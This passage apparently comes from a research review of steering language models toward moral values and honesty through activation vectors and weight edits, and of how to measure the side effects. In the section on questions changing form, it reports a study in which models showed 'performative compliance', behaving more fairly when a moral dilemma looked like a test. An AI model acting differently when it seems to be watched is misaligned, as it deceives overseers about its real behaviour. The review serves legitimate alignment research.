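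The shared part resembled the effect of asking the model to apply an ethical framework without naming one. The researchers had compared an instruction to use a particular framework with a neutral instruction, so each vector combined the effect of asking for any framework with the effect of the one chosen. Agarwal and Choudhury had the same problem with weights, because their task vectors combined a preference with the skill of answering the question.

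The vectors may have been too weak to have much effect. The strengths in the main test were at most half the natural size of the difference in activations. On the new situations, no vector produced a useful gain even for its own theory. Three set-ups did produce useful gains, of about 0.09 or 0.10, on the four situations used to develop the experiment, but their specificity was near zero there too.

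Xu and Sun also tried vectors at up to twice their natural size. Only OLMo had pairs above the useful margin, and in those pairs both vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone passed the test in all three models at twice their natural size, with specificities of 0.22 to 0.28. They had much less in common with each other than the Kantian and utilitarian vectors did. The test can therefore detect a successful pair, and the moral vectors didn't fail only because they were too weak.

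Using only the part that separates the theories helped somewhat. At four times its natural size, it produced 19% to 43% of the effect of prompting, compared with at most 13% for a random vector of similar size. This supports building a dial from a direct contrast between the two theories, as Yuan and colleagues did, though they scored only which theory a reply named. It also supports building honesty vectors from honest and dishonest instructions, as Herbster and colleagues do, because the general request to behave in a certain way should then mostly cancel out.

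The scoring is the weakest part of the experiment. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, reached the same overall conclusions, but its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the first judge's (0.22 to 0.34). No humans rated the replies. The main finding is more credible because the identical replies and the geometry don't depend on either judge.

Xu and Sun did not test trained weight edits, such as adapters. An adapter might separate the theories better, because it can change how the model processes every token of the prompt. But an adapter trained only on replies to a framework instruction could learn the same general request. The test gives no reason to prefer weight edits until somebody runs it on both methods.

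### When the question changes form

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) reports that a Mistral model always agreed with one political statement in multiple choice and always disagreed with it in free text. Small changes to the prompt also affected the free-text answers, so they are an imperfect standard too. Researchers disagree about how common such conflicts are. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which answers looked nearly random after correcting for option order and labels, and another that found multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent.

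A model may also behave better when a question looks like a test. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, call this performative compliance. They adapted 100 items from *DailyDilemmas* and told models the gender and ethnicity of the people involved, either directly or through a logic puzzle. Both versions used the same dilemmas and identities, but the puzzle hid the identity labels.

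The researchers counted how often learning a person's identity made a model switch away from the option that was better for that person. Across 13 models, hiding the label raised this rate by 4.4 points on average. The rate of switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The models nearly always solved the puzzles, and the difference remained when the researchers looked only at correct solutions.

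For the smaller open-weight models, the effort of solving a puzzle explained most of the difference, so the difference is weak evidence that they were performing for a test. Performing for a test is a better explanation for the leading models, although their shifts were smaller and a few models, including GPT-4o, moved the other way. Shafiei and colleagues did not steer any models, but their result suggests that a steering intervention tuned on obvious moral dilemmas may work less well when the moral issue is harder to spot.

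### From questionnaires to advice

Jung and colleagues tested whether a moral questionnaire predicts the advice a model gives. They gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures the same five moral concerns that Yu and colleagues steered. They then asked the models for advice on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work, and had GPT-4o score how much the advice supported each concern. The correlations between questionnaire scores and advice were weak or negative.

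Scores on the questionnaires did correlate with one another roughly as psychologists would expect. Models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), and those that scored higher on fairness tended to score lower on hostile sexism (−0.37). A model's answers can therefore form a sensible pattern across questionnaires without predicting much about how it behaves.

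This weakens one of the arguments for Yu and colleagues' moral vectors, since the human-like pattern in their results came only from questions about values. Jung and colleagues' evidence isn't conclusive, though, because they compared different models. Raising one model's concern for care might still change its advice, even if the questionnaire can't rank models by how caring their advice is. Steering a model and scoring its advice would test this directly.

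*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites other work that also found a substantial gap between the preferences models stated and those their choices revealed. Choosing an action in a dilemma is closer to conduct than rating a statement is, but the model is still answering a question rather than acting.

### Why researchers still use forced choices

A forced choice takes little compute because the model has to produce only one word. That makes it practical to test many steering strengths, random seeds and controls, which steering experiments often lack. Methods are also easy to compare, because every method is tested on the same questions and a program can score the answers without a judge. The probabilities of Yes and No can also reveal a small shift long before the answer flips.

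A model's choices in dilemmas can also predict its other behaviour. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) infers models' values from their choices in 3,000 dilemmas that involve risks such as deception and power-seeking. The inferred values predicted risky behaviour in those dilemmas and on HarmBench, a separate test of how models respond to harmful requests. This is the best evidence for the defenders, though it comes from comparing different models, not from steering them.

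The choice of dilemmas also matters, because a test that barely separates different models could miss a moderate change in one of them. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), for example, every pair of ten models had a correlation of at least 0.99 between their value-based choices on another set of 3,000 dilemmas.

Averaging over balanced forms removes much of the distortion. In Huang's experiment, models also stated their decisions in free text, and two other models classified the replies. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies and never assigned opposite decisions to the same reply. The free-text decisions had a typical correlation of 0.87 with both the balanced yes-or-no answers and ratings on a scale. Forced choices are therefore a good first test if researchers balance them, but they can't show which reasons changed or whether the model will act differently.

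### A test for weight edits and activation additions

Researchers could extend the fair test proposed for unfamiliar prompts to moral choices, with honesty and loyalty as opposed targets. Few *DailyDilemmas* items set the two against each other, so they would have to write more. The test would have six steps:

1. **Build matched pairs.** Build each kind of vector and adapter once for honesty and once for loyalty. Also build versions from the direct contrast between the two values, to remove what they have in common.
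2. **Add controls.** Use ten random vectors and ten random adapters of matching size, plus a vector and an adapter trained on replies to neutral instructions.
3. **Match the strength.** Adjust every coefficient until each intervention changes next-word probabilities on ordinary text by the same amount. Test several such levels, with positive and negative signs.
4. **Balance the questions.** Ask each dilemma in both directions and both orders, with Yes and No and with neutral labels. Report the change in leaning separately from the change in bias, and repeat the unsteered test to measure chance variation.
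5. **Read the reasons.** Have the model give its decision and reasons in free text. Judges from two other model families, who don't know which intervention produced a reply, should record the decision and score the reasons for both honesty and loyalty. People should check a sample.
6. **Test conduct.** Give the model a task in which honesty has a cost, such as writing a project report that would expose a colleague's mistake, without presenting it as a dilemma.

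Researchers should set the smallest useful specificity in advance and use the same threshold for vectors and adapters. The number of situations they need depends on how much the effect varies. Xu and Sun could rule out a useful difference between their ethical vectors with 32 situations. For Llama's tone vectors, which did work, eight situations gave a specificity of 0.28 with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.46, so comparing two successful methods would take many more situations.

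## Side effects on other values and abilities

Making a model more honest may also make it wordier or worse at arithmetic. AntiPaSTO's honesty edits also flipped answers to control questions, and some trait adapters lowered scores on standard tests. Researchers have studied such side effects in more detail for activation additions than for weight edits.

### Why one push moves several behaviours

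Directions for different behaviours can overlap. If the direction for honesty is (1, 0) and the one for bluntness is (0.6, 0.8), adding 2 units of honesty also moves the activation 1.2 units towards bluntness. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) suggest in *SteeringSafety* that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. They did not test this hypothesis, known as superposition.

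Later layers also mix directions that start out separate. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation stands for admitting uncertainty and the second for thoroughness, both before and after the next few layers, and those layers turn (x, y) into (x + y, y − x). Adding (1, 0) before these layers changes their output by (1, −1), which makes the model less thorough as well as more willing to admit uncertainty. Adding (0, 1) changes the output by (1, 1), which makes the model admit more uncertainty as well as be more thorough. Each direction therefore affects the other trait, even though the two have a cosine similarity of zero. Weight edits have the same problem, because whatever they add to the residual stream passes through the same later layers.

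### Mapping and forecasting side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found this pair of opposite effects in Gemma-3-4B. They built mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviours, from concision to strictness about refusals, on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. On each model, between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. They added each of these vectors at five strengths, and a larger model scored every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. They measured each side effect as the slope of a behaviour's score against the steering strength.

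Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which replies became more elaborate or more terse. Tests of an honesty vector should therefore check whether the steered model discloses more information or only writes longer replies.

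When steering either of two behaviours affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Cosine similarity can't predict this difference because it is the same in both directions. The best version of the measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Low similarity to the refusal direction did not indicate that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

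Ong and colleagues forecast side effects from unsteered text in three steps:

1. For each behaviour, train a linear probe r at a later layer to predict the judge's score from the activation.
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the activation at that later layer from the activation at the steered layer.
3. For a steering vector v, calculate (Wv)·r. The sign gives the direction of the side effect, and the size gives its rank.

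In the example above, W turns (1, 0) into (1, −1), and a probe for thoroughness that reads the second number gives −1. The forecasts needed about 1,300 to 2,000 replies per model, compared with about 128,000 for measuring every effect directly.

Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Where both methods applied, plain cosine similarity was only 1 to 4 points less accurate, a gap that could be due to chance. The forecast was better at ranking side effects, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It also covers behaviours that have no working vector.

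It is more useful for choosing what to check than for declaring a vector safe, because its top tenth contained only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects. The judge's scores are also uncertain. When one of the researchers rated replies without seeing those scores, the ratings met the preset standard for agreement with the judge on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

### Steering one safety behaviour and measuring the rest

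Siu and colleagues measured nine aspects of safety with 18 datasets: refusal, explicit and implicit bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours such as sycophancy, reasoning, epistemic integrity, and normative judgment, which covers everyday morality and political views. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less bias. All five of their methods change activations rather than weights.

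They define effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

effectiveness = average of (steered score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Entanglement is the typical size of the changes everywhere else:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²).

Suppose steering raises the target score from 0.60 to 0.80 and changes two other scores by +0.03 and −0.04. Effectiveness is then 0.5, entanglement is about 0.035, and the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement is about 14. Improvements in other scores count as much as losses because the measure is of precision, not harm. The table gives the ratios for Llama-3.1-8B.

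| Method | Less refusal | Less hallucination | Less bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 7.91 | 0.33 | 4.19 |
| DIM | 6.70 | 0.30 | 5.61 |
| CAA | 0.90 | 0.79 | 4.26 |
| PCA | 0.54 | 1.76 | 2.13 |
| LAT | −0.29 | 0.20 | 1.42 |

ACE and DIM remove a direction from the activations, and the other three methods add one. Removing a direction worked much better for refusal, but no method had a ratio above 1.76 for hallucination on any of the three models. Hallucination is the target closest to truthfulness, so this is discouraging for anyone who wants to make a model more truthful without changing anything else.

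Steering hardly changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2%. It changed social behaviours most, with some scores falling by up to 76%. Reducing refusals lowered accuracy on everyday moral questions by up to 26%, though the effect was negligible on Qwen. Reducing hallucination made one model's political answers up to 28% more left-leaning and another's up to 25% more right-leaning.

Siu and colleagues normally rejected any combination of layer and steering strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. Without this filter, steering had more effect on refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. They also tested conditional steering, which drops the filter but intervenes only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to a reference vector. This kept the full effect on refusal, with entanglement near the level seen with the filter.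 It was usually the most effective setting for hallucination and added little entanglement.

Conditional steering helps by leaving unrelated prompts alone, but when it does intervene, the steering direction can still affect other behaviors. On Llama, conditional steering against one kind of hallucination still made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and less accurate on moral questions. The method also did poorly on bias, because the bias prompts resembled ordinary ones and it intervened when it shouldn't have. Honesty may present a similar problem, since a model can lie in response to an ordinary question.

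### What training does to other values

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured how an intervention that targets one value changes a model's other values. They used Schwartz's theory of human values, which sorts 56 narrow values into ten groups, such as Power, Security and Benevolence. Each of the 29,568 items in their dataset pairs a social scene with an action that expresses or suppresses a value. A model rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after the intervention, and the researchers turn the ratings into a score from −1 to 1 for each group.

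The first measure divides the average change in another value by the size of the change in the target. If Security rises by 0.20 and Stimulation falls by 0.05, the result for Stimulation is −0.25. This makes interventions of different strengths roughly comparable.

The "tax" measures how much values change together. For each pair of values, the researchers correlate the changes across scenes. They square the correlations, add them up, divide by the number of values and take the square root.

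The experiments covered prompts on four models and two kinds of training on Qwen3-4B: DPO and supervised fine-tuning on example answers, both with rank-32 LoRA adapters. Interventions with similar gains sometimes had different taxes. For example, when DPO trained the model to value Power less, two checkpoints had gains of 0.105 and 0.109 but taxes of 0.134 and 0.158.

The two checkpoints' taxes of 0.134 and 0.158 correspond to typical correlations of about 0.045 and 0.053, a difference of only about 0.008. This assumes that the researchers left out each value's correlation with itself, which they presumably did, because including those would make the tax at least 1. The gap of 0.024 between the taxes may also be mostly noise, since resampling the scenes in the prompting experiments changed the tax by 0.01 to 0.02.

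The tax would also miss a serious side effect if training lowered Benevolence by the same amount in every scene, because there would be no variation to correlate. The first measure would detect it. In Schwartz's list, "honest" and "loyal" both fall under Benevolence, so an edit that raised one and lowered the other equally could leave the group's score unchanged. A test of honesty edits would therefore have to report the 56 narrow values separately.

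Neither supervised fine-tuning nor DPO was consistently better. Chen and Shen write that supervised fine-tuning gained more, but its average gain on Power across checkpoints was −0.011, compared with 0.093 for DPO. It did better on Stimulation, with an average gain of 0.253 compared with 0.081, and almost the same tax. Both methods moved Security in the wrong direction. The study did not test activation steering.

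### Abilities lost in training

LoRA training often lowers scores on standard tests only slightly. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an adapter on Qwen3-8B to write code in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. The model's MMLU score fell from 76.5% to 73.9%, and its scores on school mathematics and general programming fell by 1.5 and 0.6 points. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), LoRA caused the least forgetting of six adapter methods in 9 of 12 settings.

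Other training methods can cause much less forgetting than LoRA. *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) reports that every LoRA setting it tested caused 5.7 to 22 times as much forgetting as its own method, which limits updates that would disturb old knowledge. Four of those settings learned slightly more than the method did, but they caused 12 to 16 times as much forgetting. LoRA can also be changed to cause less forgetting. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) added a penalty that protects old knowledge while an adapter learns mathematics. The penalty preserved 4.0 more points of accuracy on the old tasks and lowered accuracy on the new one by 0.8 points, which is well within the margin of error.

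Standard tests can also miss much of the damage. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and tested them on 28 benchmarks. After legal training, one 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a harder version of MMLU, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. Supervised fine-tuning caused the most drift. DPO, which many trait adapters use, caused less and sometimes restored lost abilities. These runs used at least 60,000 examples, so a small honesty adapter may do less damage, but the results are still a reason to test more than general knowledge.

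Merging has a less predictable cost, from almost nothing to the large losses seen in some merges of eight models.

### Comparing methods at equal effect

Stronger interventions usually have larger side effects with either method. In an invented example, doubling a coefficient doubles the honesty gain but quadruples the drop in MMLU score.

| Intervention | Coefficient | Honesty gain (points) | MMLU loss (points) |
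|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Adapter | 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Vector | 3 | 15 | 9 |

To match the adapter's gain of 15 points, the vector needs a coefficient of 3 and loses nine points, whereas the adapter loses four. At a coefficient of 1, the vector seems safer because it loses only one point, but it also gains only five. Its ratio of gain to loss is then 5, compared with 3.75 for the adapter, so the ratio also makes the vector look better because it is weaker. Siu and colleagues' ratios have the same problem. LAT had a ratio of 8.37 for bias on Qwen, although no method achieved even 20% of the possible improvement on bias.

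Even within one method, the same coefficient can produce pushes of different relative size. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the model's activations at that layer. A vector of length 10 is a 10% push where activations have length 100 and a 40% push where they have length 25. This makes strengths easier to interpret, but two pushes of equal relative size can still have different effects.

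Researchers can also set a limit on ability loss and compare steering effects within it. For seven behaviours on four models, Raj chose the steering coefficient that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three ability tests within 1, 3 or 5 points. Raj then tested the same coefficients on new questions. The steering effects carried over well, but the interventions met both the effect and ability requirements in only 37.5% of cases at the one-point limit, compared with 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five. Some interventions that passed still damaged abilities the three tests didn't cover.

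The one-point test is strict because it uses the largest loss within the confidence interval. If steering changed 2% of 1,500 answers, half for the better and half for the worse, the interval would still extend to a loss of about 0.7 points. A developer who wants to guarantee a loss of less than one point needs many more questions.

### Prompts as the baseline to beat

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of intervention with the same suite of 15 measures, called SteerScope. One scores how clearly a reply expresses a target concept, and eleven score side effects on things such as fluency, relevance, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, bias and refusals. The other three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. The researchers tested 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, using up to 500 concepts.

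The baseline is a prompt in which a short instruction, written by another language model for each concept, comes before the user's question. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than this baseline without causing larger side effects on average. On the larger model, A-PSR, which adjusts a trained vector for each token, increased concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2 but worsened the eleven side-effect scores by an average of 12% of their range.

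The result hardly depends on how the side effects are weighted. In more than 99.8% of a million random weightings, no method beat the prompt on both effect and damage. That share fell to about 90% when most of the weight was on a few measures.

SteerScope also tests LoRA and full fine-tuning, but at only one strength each, so the researchers could not plot how the damage from these methods grows with their effect. The full results still allow some comparisons. The table shows the gain in concept expression and the losses in relevance and fluency on English prompts, all on scales from 0 to 2.

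| Method | 2B: gain | 2B: relevance loss | 2B: fluency loss | 9B: gain | 9B: relevance loss | 9B: fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

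On the smaller model, LoRA and FLAS, a trained activation method, had almost the same effect, but FLAS lost more than twice as much relevance. On the larger model, LoRA and A-PSR did about the same damage, but A-PSR had over 70% more effect. LoRA did much better than the mean-difference vector on both models. Whether weight edits or activation methods do better therefore depends on which methods are compared. Training seems to matter more than where the intervention enters the model, as it did in *Why Steering Works*.

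Side effects also grew on unfamiliar prompts. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to four other languages, most methods kept their effect but reduced the relevance of replies more. On the larger model, LoRA's loss of relevance rose from 0.19 to 0.51, while A-PSR's rose only from 0.20 to 0.27. Measuring damage only on familiar prompts can therefore seriously underestimate it. However, the methods only had to bring a concept into a reply, which is easy to request in a prompt. Prompts may be a weaker baseline for honesty when another instruction tells the model to lie.

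*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) tested a target closer to honesty. It compared LoRA with SKOP, a method that steers the attention heads' queries, on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B. LoRA had less effect on truthfulness and did more damage to other abilities. Weakening SKOP to match LoRA's effect would probably not change the comparison in LoRA's favor, since it should also reduce SKOP's side effects. But the researchers trained LoRA on the small datasets normally used to build steering vectors. A larger training set might have changed the result, because in SteerScope LoRA needed more examples to approach its full effect, while mean-difference vectors kept much of theirs with only a few.
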